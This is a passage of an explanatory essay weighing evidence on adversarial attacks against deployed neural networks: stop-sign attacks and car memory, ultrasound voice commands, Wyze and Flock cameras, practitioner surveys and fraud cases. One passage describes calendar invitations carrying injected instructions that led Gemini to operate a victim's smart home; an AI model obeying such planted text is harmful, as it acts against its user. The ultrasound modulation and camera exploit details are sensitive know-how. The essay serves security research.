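The car stores a sign in memory after detecting it once, which makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. To hide a real sign, an attacker has to prevent the car from detecting it throughout the approach, whereas a single false detection is enough to create a false sign.

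Suppose a car has 20 chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and each result is independent of the others. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign for the whole approach on about 12% of passes (0.9²⁰). An appearing attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each chance would show a false sign at least once on about 88% of passes (1 − 0.9²⁰). To hide a sign for the whole approach on even half of passes, an attack would have to succeed about 97% of the time at each chance.

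The moments of a real approach are not independent. If an attack either worked or failed for the whole approach, the hiding attack would succeed on 90% of passes and the appearing attack on 10%. Real attacks fall between this extreme and full independence, so the 12% and 88% figures illustrate the effect of memory but do not predict results on a road.

A manufacturer could make false signs less likely by requiring more than one detection before the car remembers a sign. If the car in the example needs three detections in 20 moments, the appearing attack's success rate falls from 88% to 32%. But the hiding attack's success rate rises from 12% to 68%, because the car now ignores a real sign that it detects only once or twice. The best rule depends on whether a missed stop sign or a false one is more dangerous, and on which attack is more likely.

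Speed matters too. Wang and colleagues calculate the number of chances as

m = d / (v × t),

where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to see the sign before remembering it. In their tests, one second was enough. If d is 50 metres and t is one second, a car travelling at 5 mph gets about 22 chances, while one travelling at 30 mph gets fewer than four. With four chances, the hiding attack in the example would succeed on 66% of passes instead of 12%. The slow tests on the roof may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a normal road.

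To see how memory would affect published results, Wang and colleagues reprinted the attacks, filmed them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, and ran the pictures through research networks. They multiplied the success rates at the different distances to estimate how often an attack would hide the sign for the whole approach, then averaged the estimates over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of values for t.

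When the researchers knew the network's weights, Eykholt's attack hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. But the rate was only 10.0% at distances of 5 to 10 metres, where a car with a memory would usually detect the sign. Over the car's whole approach to the sign, the attack's estimated success rate was 6.6%. The average per frame and the estimate for the whole approach were 87.1% and 45.1% for Zhao's attack, and 47.5% and 5.2% for Jia's. In transfer attacks on six other networks, the three attacks averaged 39.1% per frame and 12.6% for the whole approach.

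Zhao's group had also designed an appearing attack, which was less effective than its hiding attack when judged frame by frame. But when memory was taken into account, the appearing attack succeeded 64.2% of the time in transfer tests, compared with 12.4% for the hiding attack. These estimates are less reliable than the results from the cars because they come from applying a formula to research networks, and that formula treats the moments as independent.

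Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on the cars. It cannot be the only reason, because C1 had no such memory and still resisted all six combinations tried on it. C2 had a memory, and it was the only car the attacks defeated. The two successful designs must have kept the stop sign hidden from C2 for roughly 20 seconds on each run, which makes them more impressive than the small number of runs might suggest.

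The car park tests didn't include appearing attacks, but there is other evidence that such attacks work on products. Keen Security Lab had found it easier to create a fake lane line than to hide a real one. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University reported that a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver assistance unit, treated projected images as real objects even when the images appeared for only a fraction of a second. According to the researchers, Mobileye replied that its product had no flaw because it had recognised a picture of a road sign. The network did work as Mobileye described, but a driver could still see the wrong speed limit on the dashboard.

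### Voices, invitations and a home camera

In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University in China found a way to give voice assistants commands that people nearby can't hear. Their method, which they called DolphinAttack, shifted recorded commands to frequencies above 20 kilohertz, too high for human hearing. It worked on phones, speakers and other devices with assistants such as Siri, Google Now and Alexa. The researchers used it to start a video call on an iPhone, switch a phone to airplane mode and change the destination in an Audi's navigation system.

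The attack works because microphones are slightly nonlinear. Let m(t) be the spoken command and f a frequency above the range of hearing. The attacker plays

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) × cos(2πft).

The microphone's output is approximately A × s(t) + B × s(t)², where B is small. The squared part expands into several terms, one of which is B × m(t), the original command at its original frequency. The device then filters out frequencies too high to be speech, so the speech recogniser receives the command with a little distortion, very like an ordinary voice.

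The network in this attack correctly transcribes the words that reach it, so training it on adversarial examples would be the wrong remedy. The Zhejiang team proposed microphones that block ultrasound and software to detect the traces left by the conversion. With the original equipment, the attacker had to be within about two metres of the device. A burglar outside a house could not easily open its smart lock that way, but someone on a crowded train could get close enough to a phone.

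By 2025, an attacker could operate some household devices from anywhere in the world. Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair sent calendar invitations whose titles contained instructions for Gemini, Google's language-model assistant. Gemini read the titles when the victim asked about the week's appointments. The instructions were to wait until the victim typed an ordinary reply, such as "thanks", and then use Gemini's connection to Google's smart home system. In the researchers' demonstration, Gemini switched off the lights, opened the shutters and turned on the boiler.

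This is a prompt injection, like the printed signs used to make a robot car proceed. The weakness lies partly in the network, but the harm also depended on Google's decision to let the same assistant read strangers' invitations and operate the boiler. The researchers reported the attack to Google in February 2025 and published their work that August. Google said it knew of no criminal use of the technique. It added filters for suspicious instructions and asked users to confirm more of the assistant's actions.

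Asking the user to confirm an action is an ordinary engineering measure, and it can work even if the model remains easy to mislead. It is less useful if the assistant asks so often that people stop reading the questions. An attacker who sends an invitation needs no materials, doesn't have to be present and can try thousands of people at once, unlike one who puts stickers on a stop sign. The attack is therefore worth taking seriously, although an attacker has no obvious way to make money by opening a stranger's shutters.

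Home cameras are harder to attack from a distance, but their owners can take them apart. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) at HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, studied three cameras from Wyze, a maker of cheap home security devices. They wanted to attack the network that detects people. Wyze advertised that this network ran on the camera itself, so they first had to find it there.

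The researchers got into an older camera, the V3, with publicly available hacking software. In a temporary folder they found the programs that ran the detector and a readable text file listing the objects it could report and the scores required for a detection. Those thresholds would help anyone designing an adversarial patch, because the patch has to bring the score below them. The network was stored as a large block of data inside one of the programs, and its input was a colour image of 448 by 256 pixels.

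The camera had downloaded these files from Wyze's servers. Tracey and colleagues watched the traffic to learn how to request them. The requests used details such as the camera's model and firmware version, which anyone can look up. They downloaded the files for both the V3 and the newer V3 Pro. A burglar normally has no copy of the neural network in the camera he wants to avoid, but this one was available from the manufacturer.

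The researchers used an old-fashioned vulnerability to run their own software on the V3 Pro. During setup, the owner gives the camera the name of a Wi-Fi network. The camera inserted this name into a system command without checking it, so anyone who entered a command instead of a name could make the camera run it with full privileges. Wyze fixed the flaw in January 2024, before the researchers could report it, but released a new model, the V4, with the same flaw in March. Wyze fixed the V4 after the researchers reported the flaw.

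The vulnerability is mainly useful for studying one's own camera, since an attacker would have to put someone else's camera into setup mode to exploit it. However, a patch that works on one's own camera may also work on a stranger's camera of the same model. The work still took considerable skill. The V3 Pro's detector needed a special chip that the researchers could not simulate on a computer, so they had to run the detector on the camera. On their first attempt, it drew boxes in the wrong places.

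They also found files on the V3 Pro with names suggesting networks for detecting faces, vehicles and number plates. The camera did not seem to use them, and it kept working after the researchers deleted them. Counting the networks on this device would therefore have overestimated how many were making decisions.

### A patterned car and a Flock camera

In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras record passing vehicles for American police forces. He had covered the car in vinyl printed with a bright, chaotic pattern. He said the camera photographed the car but its software did not classify it as a car.

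Flock's system records a vehicle's make, colour, damage and roof rack as well as its number plate, so a driver can't avoid identification just by obscuring the plate. A car the software doesn't detect should not enter the searchable records. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports that Swearingen had spent about a year on his project, noRecognition, and run around 31 million tests before wrapping the car.

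Swearingen announced the result himself, and it came from one public test with one car. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech news report from soon afterwards, noted that nobody had published an independent audit, the camera's raw logs or a complete video. Swearingen was also selling patterned T-shirts through a Kickstarter campaign, which Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* describes. According to Centrum.cz, the campaign had raised more than $40,000 against a target of $5,000.

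He keeps his strongest patterns secret so that camera companies cannot train their networks to recognise them. This is sensible, but it also prevents other researchers from checking those patterns. He has tested his work on eleven vision models and admits that no single pattern fools them all.

A more detailed test followed in September, when the YouTube channel Donut Media filmed the Yaris in front of a Flock camera. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three stages. Without the wrap, the car was identified as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera does not save a picture if its confidence is below 75%. When the pattern covered only the car's body, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to respond only when the team covered the windows as well.

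The film supports a narrower claim than the August headlines made. A pattern over the body and windows defeated one camera, at least once, but a pattern on the body alone did not. Donut Media had helped wrap the car and presented it at Def Con, so the film was not independent confirmation. A fair test would also include a car with plain vinyl over its body and windows. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering the glass.

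It would also help to know how often the camera misses ordinary cars. Later in September, hackers took down a Flock camera and gave a copy of its data to journalists at Wired and 404 Media. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) summarises their findings. In about 21 days, the camera photographed more than 50,000 vehicles and generated 1.6 million images. It ran out of storage space some 27,000 times while saving pictures, and it sometimes crashed. It also mistook bumper stickers for number plates, and in one case an American flag on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. A camera with these problems may sometimes miss an undisguised car.

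According to the data, the camera takes between about 28 and 100 pictures when something moves into view. Software on the camera looks for vehicles, plates, people and bicycles and crops the relevant parts, and Flock's servers then read the plate and identify the model. If a single detection is enough for the camera to send a picture, a wrap has to hide the car in every one. An attacker hiding a stop sign from a car that remembers earlier detections faces the same difficulty. The camera also looks for plates separately, so it might find the plate even if it fails to recognise the car.

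The wrap covers the car's windows, which few drivers would accept, and a witness would almost certainly remember the car. Carscoops calls it an interesting but wildly impractical proof of concept. The musician and journalist Benn Jordan has shown a less conspicuous alternative, a clear sticker that confuses the software but leaves the number plate readable to people.

Flock reportedly responded about the stolen camera, saying that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal, that it takes security seriously, and that it had received no report through its public disclosure policy. The theft may matter more for future attacks than the wrap. If the copied data include the detector, anyone who has them can test new patterns privately as often as they like, without parking a wrapped car in front of a working camera.

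## Practitioner surveys and reports of real attacks

Almost everyone who attacked those products was a researcher or hobbyist who meant to publish the result. Step 3 of the case for priority depends on attackers who instead want to steal, hide or obstruct, and who have no easier way to do so than deceiving a neural network. Researchers have looked for such attackers by questioning people who build and protect machine learning systems and by searching public incident records.

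### What companies feared in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in fields such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity.

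Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which of eleven attacks would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing, two chose digital adversarial examples and none chose physical adversarial examples. The published counts add up to 29, so they contain a small error. The researchers suspect that Microsoft's chatbot Tay had made poisoning famous, and that physical attacks came last because the organisations had no cars or drones. The lack of votes for physical attacks is therefore almost no evidence about what carmakers or camera makers feared.

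Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 out of 28. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried mainly about malware and fraudulent emails, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

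Kumar and colleagues list what machine learning security lacked compared with ordinary software security. Developers had little guidance on writing secure machine learning code and few tools for testing it automatically. Security staff had no logs for tracing an attack on a model, no shared methods of detecting one, and no plan for responding. A company with none of these might report no attacks simply because it could not detect them.

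The team also asked for a public catalogue of attacks, like the one that MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps for ordinary computer intrusions. Microsoft and MITRE published a first version in October 2020, and MITRE has since developed it into ATLAS.

### What practitioners had seen by 2022

Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022). Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and eight of those had seen it happen more than four times. The researchers then asked for a short description of what had happened.

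| What the 24 people described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of a model | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as the theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five replies, or 3.6% of the sample, clearly concerned machine learning, and some of these were doubtful cases. Two of the three evasion reports were about image recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths. These were the only replies about vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third evasion report came from human resources, where job seekers had spammed a system to improve their chances.

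One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who labelled training data feared that automation threatened their jobs, so they either stalled or sabotaged the labelling, which required no mathematics.

If the two vehicle reports described accidents, the count falls to three people in 139, or about 2%, none of whom reported an attack on a camera, a phone or a car. However, nine of the 24 replies were unclear, and some may have been about real attacks on models.

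Grosse and colleagues recruited first from their own contacts and then by sending direct messages to members of online communities for machine learning practitioners, so their sample was not random. One of these communities was for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for testing models against attacks, so the sample probably included more people than usual who were looking for attacks. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire and declined to take part because they felt they knew too little, had never met the problem or considered it irrelevant. Both the recruitment and the refusals would tend to make attacks look more common than they were.

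Other features of the sample could have led the survey to undercount attacks. One person declined, citing confidentiality, and a company that has been attacked has more to keep confidential. As many as 35 participants may have been academics without industry experience. Healthcare and IT security were the largest groups, so few participants may have worked on products that a stranger could attack with a sticker.

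If the sample had been random, five reports out of 139 would put the true share between about 1% and 8%. It was not random, so this range covers only chance error, and the error from how participants were recruited could be larger. The survey is evidence that some practitioners believed they had seen attacks on machine learning, but it can't be used to estimate what share of companies had suffered one.

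Comparisons within the sample are more dependable. Before mentioning any particular attack, the researchers asked participants to name the most pressing security challenges in their AI work. They counted 52 mentions of data problems, 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control, and 21 of attacks on machine learning. Evasion came up three times. Although the sample leaned towards people interested in attacks, participants were more worried about other problems.

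About half the participants thought an attack on their AI systems within the next year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it was likely or very likely. Those who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach the model's input, or that nobody would have a reason to try. Participants who knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. Their knowledge may have caused the concern or resulted from it, so low concern among untrained workers is poor evidence that the danger is small.

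### How much access outsiders have

Some of the same researchers then surveyed 271 practitioners about access between April and July 2023. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, reports the results. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn messages and online communities, and did not pay them. About 9% of the participants' companies were carmakers or their suppliers.

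In the survey, 4.1% of participants described a system in which an outsider could both inspect the model and submit inputs, as a white-box evasion attack requires. The figure rose to 34.6% if the attacker did not need to inspect the model. Nearly half said that outsiders could not query their model.

The participants who allowed queries tended to allow either very few or any number. About 16% limited outsiders to fewer than 100 queries, another 16% set no limit, and just under 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with eleven papers on black-box attacks, and the attacks in eight of them needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Those attacks would not work against systems with the stricter limit, and an attacker would have no need to keep the number of queries so low where there is no limit.

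On poisoning, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data. But 48.1% retrained models from third parties, so an attacker might get a backdoor into their products through those models without touching their data.

These answers describe only the access that practitioners knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be greater. This is likely true of devices. A developer who ships a model inside an app might well answer that outsiders cannot see it, although researchers have extracted hundreds of models from apps. A doorbell maker may offer no way to query its model online, but anyone who buys the doorbell can show it as many patterns as they like. The 4.1% figure is therefore probably too low for phones, and the query limits do little to restrict attackers of cameras and cars.

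The survey also asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, as if people had been guessing, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller, with 12 professionals surveyed. The researchers recruited them through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for alumni of the researchers' university, and paid each of them $5. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects.

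Even in a random sample, five out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 15% to 72%. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so its existence doesn't show that anyone has. The paper came out in February 2026, but some of its recruitment took place at the 2023 conference, so it is weak evidence about practitioners' experience in 2026. Its other participants were 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, all security enthusiasts, who tried two hacking puzzles about machine learning. Only one had learned about attacks on machine learning from earlier puzzles of this kind.

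None of these surveys measures p, the share of a network's predictions that are under attack. A practitioner who has seen one attack in five years would answer yes to Grosse's 2022 question, and so would a practitioner who sees a thousand a day.

### Cases from the public record

ATLAS separates exercises, in which researchers or testers attack a system, from incidents, which are real attacks. The AI Incident Database, run by a separate non-profit project, collects reports, mostly from the press, of harm involving AI. Both depend on somebody noticing an event and deciding to report it publicly.

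The best-known attack on driverless cars used traffic cones. In July 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel began placing cones on the bonnets of taxis run by Cruise and Waymo. Each car stayed still until somebody removed the cone. The activists wanted to obstruct the taxis before California's regulators voted on expanding the service, and they published instructions that anyone could follow. Waymo called the practice vandalism.

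Other people attacked self-driving cars without trying to fool their perception systems. A crowd in San Francisco set fire to a Waymo taxi in February 2024, and people in Los Angeles burned several more during protests in June 2025. Hackers also took down a Flock camera in September 2026 without using a patterned car to fool it.

Some drivers cover their number plates, bend them or fit forged ones to avoid tolls and speed cameras. In March 2024, New York City and New York State set up a joint task force to find such cars. These drivers have a steady financial motive and can alter the camera's input at any time, so they meet most of the conditions in step 3, but they already have a cheap method that works.

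ATLAS describes two people in China who fooled the government tax service's face verification. They bought high-quality photographs and personal details on the black market and used software to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces blinked. They then ran the face check on modified phones that replaced the camera feed with these videos, and issued false invoices through a shell company. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in about $77 million.

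According to another ATLAS entry, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in various wigs. ID.me, which verified claimants, compared the photograph on each licence with a selfie, and he took the selfies in the matching wigs. The state paid at least $3.4 million.

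In a third case, which involved no forgery, Chinese media reported in 2021 that a court in Nanning had sent a man to prison for stealing from his former girlfriend through her phone. While she slept, he unlocked it with her finger and lifted her eyelids to pass the payment app's face recognition.

| Case | Attacker's method | What the recognition software got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in San Francisco | A cone on the bonnet | Probably nothing, since the object was real |
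| Toll and speed cameras in New York | A covered, bent or forged plate | It failed to read the plate, or correctly read a false one |
| Chinese tax service | A prepared video in place of the camera's picture | It accepted an animated photograph as a live person |
| Unemployment claims in California | The same wig on the licence and in the selfie | Nothing, since both pictures showed the same man |
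| Payment app in Nanning | The sleeping owner's own face | It recognised her but did not detect that she was asleep |

Nobody in these cases is known to have computed an adversarial example. Under the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues prefer, the blinking video would count as one, because the criminals designed it to cause a mistake. It is the only case in the table where the network clearly gave a wrong answer about a face. But the criminals tried to make the video look like a real person, which is almost the opposite of searching for a faint pattern that only a network would detect.

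Adversarial training against small pixel changes would not have prevented any of these attacks. The tax service needed to know whether the picture came from a real camera. California could have compared each licence with the records of the office that issued it. A taxi company can send someone to remove the cone, or let a remote operator decide whether the car may move. These remedies are ordinary security engineering, as Raff and colleagues would expect.

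The face verification cases still support a narrower version of step 3. They show that people with a strong motive attack systems built on neural networks, control what those systems receive, and make large sums doing so. If banks and governments block substituted videos and forged licences, a computed pattern might become the cheapest method left.

### Why attackers guess

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) offers the most developed explanation of why attackers mostly use such simple methods. It argues that attackers choose the method that reaches their goal with the fewest resources, which is seldom one that requires the gradient, and that defenders should prepare for the most likely attacks. The team included researchers at Meta and Norton, which have records of attacks that universities rarely see.

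Part of the difficulty for attackers comes from the other defenses around a model. In slides for a conference talk in February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook detects spam. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on sending many queries. Later layers mix learned models with other rules, and deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few items reach. A spammer whose picture fools the final network still has to get it past the earlier layers.

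The attacker may also be unable to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system invisible if the people it judges cannot see its output. These people may learn of a decision only after a long delay, or never, and other systems may have influenced it. Attacks that refine an image through repeated queries do not work on an invisible system, because the attacker gets no answers. A roadside camera is invisible in this sense because a driver who passes it in a patterned car cannot see its output, whereas a phone with face unlock shows the result at once by unlocking or staying locked.

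Skilled labour is expensive too. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get fraudulent web pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of web pages. Academic researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, which would rank the winners' method as easier even though it may have taken much more of the team's time.

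Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in an online discussion in July 2022 that a criminal business needs a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing obvious in common. He thought the expense lay in building that tool, rather than in calculating an adversarial example. Plenty of ordinary attacks already got past detectors, so he saw no reason to prioritize adversarial examples.

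According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, computed attacks are also impractical against network intrusion detectors, because intruders do not have the model's gradients and outsiders cannot normally query such systems. The most practical attacks are changes made without any knowledge of the model.

The argument that these attacks take too much effort is strong for attackers who work alone and start from nothing, but weaker once an expert has turned the work into a product others can use. Artists already use Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago that make small changes to a picture to disrupt image generators trained on it. They can do this without knowing anything about gradients. If the patterns on Bill Swearingen's T-shirts work, buyers don't need that knowledge either.

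Language models that write software have also made programming easier since 2022. If Berlin was right that the engineering takes more effort than the calculation, they reduce the larger part of the work. But they help criminals build ordinary attacks too, so it is unclear whether computed attacks become relatively more attractive. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out powerful adversaries who turn to the models in future.

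### One set of phishing pages, two readings

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" offers less evidence for that claim than its title suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its deep learning detector of phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, and an expert had to decide on them.

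They examined these pages by hand and found that most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that phishers had known for decades. They asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Others have drawn a different conclusion from the same material. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes over 9,000 phishing sites that evaded a commercial detector and treats them as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. It acknowledges that these techniques may differ from those in computer vision research, because the attackers used their knowledge of phishing. *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, an entry in the online catalogue PromptRiskDB, seems to cover the same case, which it describes as a real incident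 involving adversarial examples.

Part of the disagreement is about words. A phisher who distorts a bank's logo until the detector stops recognising it has made an adversarial example in the broad sense, even without using gradients. But "evaded" overstates the result. According to the slides, the detector was unsure and passed the pages to experts, which is closer to a security system working as intended.

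The sample is also limited to pages on which the detector was uncertain, so no expert would have looked at an attacker's page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless. Many published attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the altered input near the point of uncertainty. Pages made this way might well have turned up among the 9,000, but pages altered further, until the detector was confident they were harmless, would not have.

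### Attacks that leave no report

An attack becomes public only if the victim notices it, recognises that someone has manipulated a model, and tells others. If companies noticed one attack in ten, correctly identified one in five of those, and published one in ten of the identified attacks, one attack in 500 would become public. At that rate, 1,500 independent attacks would produce three public reports on average, with a 5% chance of producing none. An empty public record would therefore be compatible with as many as 1,500 attacks.

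Nobody has measured the three rates, which surely differ between products. The owner of a doorbell camera that misses a burglar may conclude that the camera was faulty or facing the wrong way. A bank eventually discovers that a borrower used an invented identity, because the loan is never repaid, but by then it may have kept only the picture the borrower submitted. The bank also has little reason to tell competitors and customers that its face check failed.

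Voluntary reporting also distorts the comparison between simple and computed attacks. The press is likely to cover a driverless taxi that has been set on fire or has a traffic cone on its bonnet, but stickers computed to make a neural network misread a road sign can pass for ordinary vandalism. Incident databases that draw on the press will therefore overrepresent conspicuous attacks, which tend to be simple.

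Fraud cases are less vulnerable to this objection because police and prosecutors have to establish how the criminals carried out the fraud. In the Chinese and Californian cases, investigators reconstructed the method in detail and found prepared videos and wigs. A few successful prosecutions cannot represent all fraud, since the cleverest criminals may be the hardest to catch, but they are better evidence about criminals' methods than an absence of reports.

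The absence of reports is not evidence that hidden attacks are common, either, since attacks that nobody has ever tried would also go unreported. Companies could answer much of the question by searching their own logs. For example, a bank could re-examine the face checks for accounts that later proved fraudulent and count how many of the pictures contained a computed pattern, to estimate p for that bank.

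### Injuries and deaths

There does not appear to be any public report that attributes an injury or death to an adversarial example, whether computed or improvised. The two vehicle errors in the 2022 survey come closest, but the respondents mentioned no injuries and doubted there was an attacker.

Recognition errors have contributed to a death even without an attack. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American crash investigators found that the car's software had detected her several seconds earlier but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and did not predict her path correctly. The operator, who should have been watching the road, was looking at her phone. The crash supports step 1, that errors in such systems can cause serious harm, but is not evidence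 for step 3.

A lack of reported fatal attacks on cars is stronger evidence that few have happened than a lack of reports would be for burglary or fraud. People notice a fatal crash, the police examine the scene, and regulators in some countries require companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. If attackers had caused many deaths by altering signs, investigators would probably have found at least one of the signs. They would be much less likely to find a projected image, which disappears when the attacker switches off the projector.

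## Research papers: how many there are and how they justify the work

Researchers have published many thousands of papers on adversarial examples, though the public record has no confirmed case of one injuring anyone. The introductions often cite cars, cameras and smart devices. If wider deployment led researchers to write these papers, the number of papers would be some evidence of how seriously specialists take the danger. But researchers also write more papers when a topic is fashionable or easy to publish on.

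### How many papers there are

Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many published defences, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples from arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Carlini (2018) gave the total as "1000+" on a page last updated in November 2019. The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

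A research group at Waseda University has continued Carlini's list, using a program trained on its entries to recognise similar papers. By 1 September 2026 the group had added 2,806 papers, or about 244 a month. Under Carlini, the list had grown by an average of about 180 a month after November 2019.

This difference does not show that the field is still growing, because Carlini's average covers nearly six years. If he added 80 papers a month at the start and the number rose steadily, he would have been adding about 280 a month by the end, more than Waseda's program finds. The program's totals for July and August 2026 were 220 and 226, slightly below its average for the earlier months.

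The two lists also use different rules. Carlini set the scope of his own list, while Waseda's program gives each new paper a percentage score based on its words and includes it if the score is at least 40%. In a test on papers held back from training, a paper that belonged on the list outscored one that did not about 99.8% of the time. The program could still add many irrelevant papers because relevant ones are rare. If 200 of 20,000 new papers belonged on the list and the program wrongly accepted 0.5% of the others, it would add 99 irrelevant papers.

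Some of the August entries look like mistakes, including one about improving image generators and one about a mathematical game of allocating resources. Raising the cut-off score from 40% to 50% would remove 55 of the 226 papers, about a quarter of the month's total.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Adversarial machine learning* uses a broader definition and counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. China's 8,984 articles make up 27% of the total, which implies about 33,000 worldwide. Growth over the period varied enormously between countries:

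| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% |
| South Korea | 930 | 64% |
| Germany | 905 | −13% |

All machine learning research expanded quickly in these years, so the totals alone do not show that researchers became more interested in attacks. Adversarial papers make up a larger share of the field only if their number grows faster than the number of all machine learning papers. In the United States, the number of adversarial papers fell by 9% while machine learning research as a whole certainly grew, so their share must have fallen. China's adversarial papers increased by 105%, so their share rose only if the country's total machine learning output grew by less than that.

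### What the introductions promise

Papers that cite the same uses of neural networks differ greatly in how closely their experiments match those uses. Eykholt's group justified its 2017 stop sign experiment by pointing to neural networks in cars and other machines, but tested a classifier on pictures already cropped to the sign.

In 2019 Thys and colleagues cited surveillance cameras as a reason for their work. Their experiment fit that reason more closely, since they hid real people from a detector, though not from a commercial camera system.

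More recently, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, cited the widespread use of networks that detect objects with lidar. They objected that many earlier digital attacks alter the recorded points or a computer model of an object in ways that nobody could reproduce physically, and that earlier physical experiments are hard to repeat because each group uses different equipment. They proposed a standard procedure that does not depend on the device. Their justification fits their work well, because they set out to close the gap between the real-world use they cited and the usual experiments.

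Surveys often still justify the research by pointing to deployed systems, even when their own subject is something else. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) begin *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* with self-driving vehicles, robots, spam filters and malware detectors, but they acknowledge that the most researched areas, image classification and language processing, largely shaped their classification of attacks. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) also begins with deployment in critical settings and warns of car crashes, although the study counts citations.

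A reader who sees the same warning about crashes in hundreds of introductions may mistake it for hundreds of separate findings, although most of those papers did not test a car. Mentioning a possible use is not dishonest, and a survey or theoretical paper does not need to experiment on a car.

### Attackers who may change only a little

The most thorough criticism of these justifications came from Gilmer and colleagues in 2018. They focused on papers about defences, which called small changes to pictures a "major security concern in real-world applications". They found that these papers seldom mentioned a real use, almost never discussed one at length, and had not tried to secure a real product.

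None of the realistic attackers that Gilmer and colleagues described, from phone thieves to video pirates, had to keep their changes invisible. The usual limit on changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it can change many pixel values by a large amount, so the limit rules it out. The same limit allows other changes that are easier to see.

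Researchers had suggested that a driver might subtly alter a number plate to avoid speeding fines. This would achieve little because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, a person may review the photograph, and a driver can challenge a wrongly issued fine. It still seems a better case for a subtle change, because the driver wants the plate to look normal if the police stop him. But he would do better with a spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud, which also work against a human reviewer. Drivers in New York later used methods of this kind when they covered and bent their plates.

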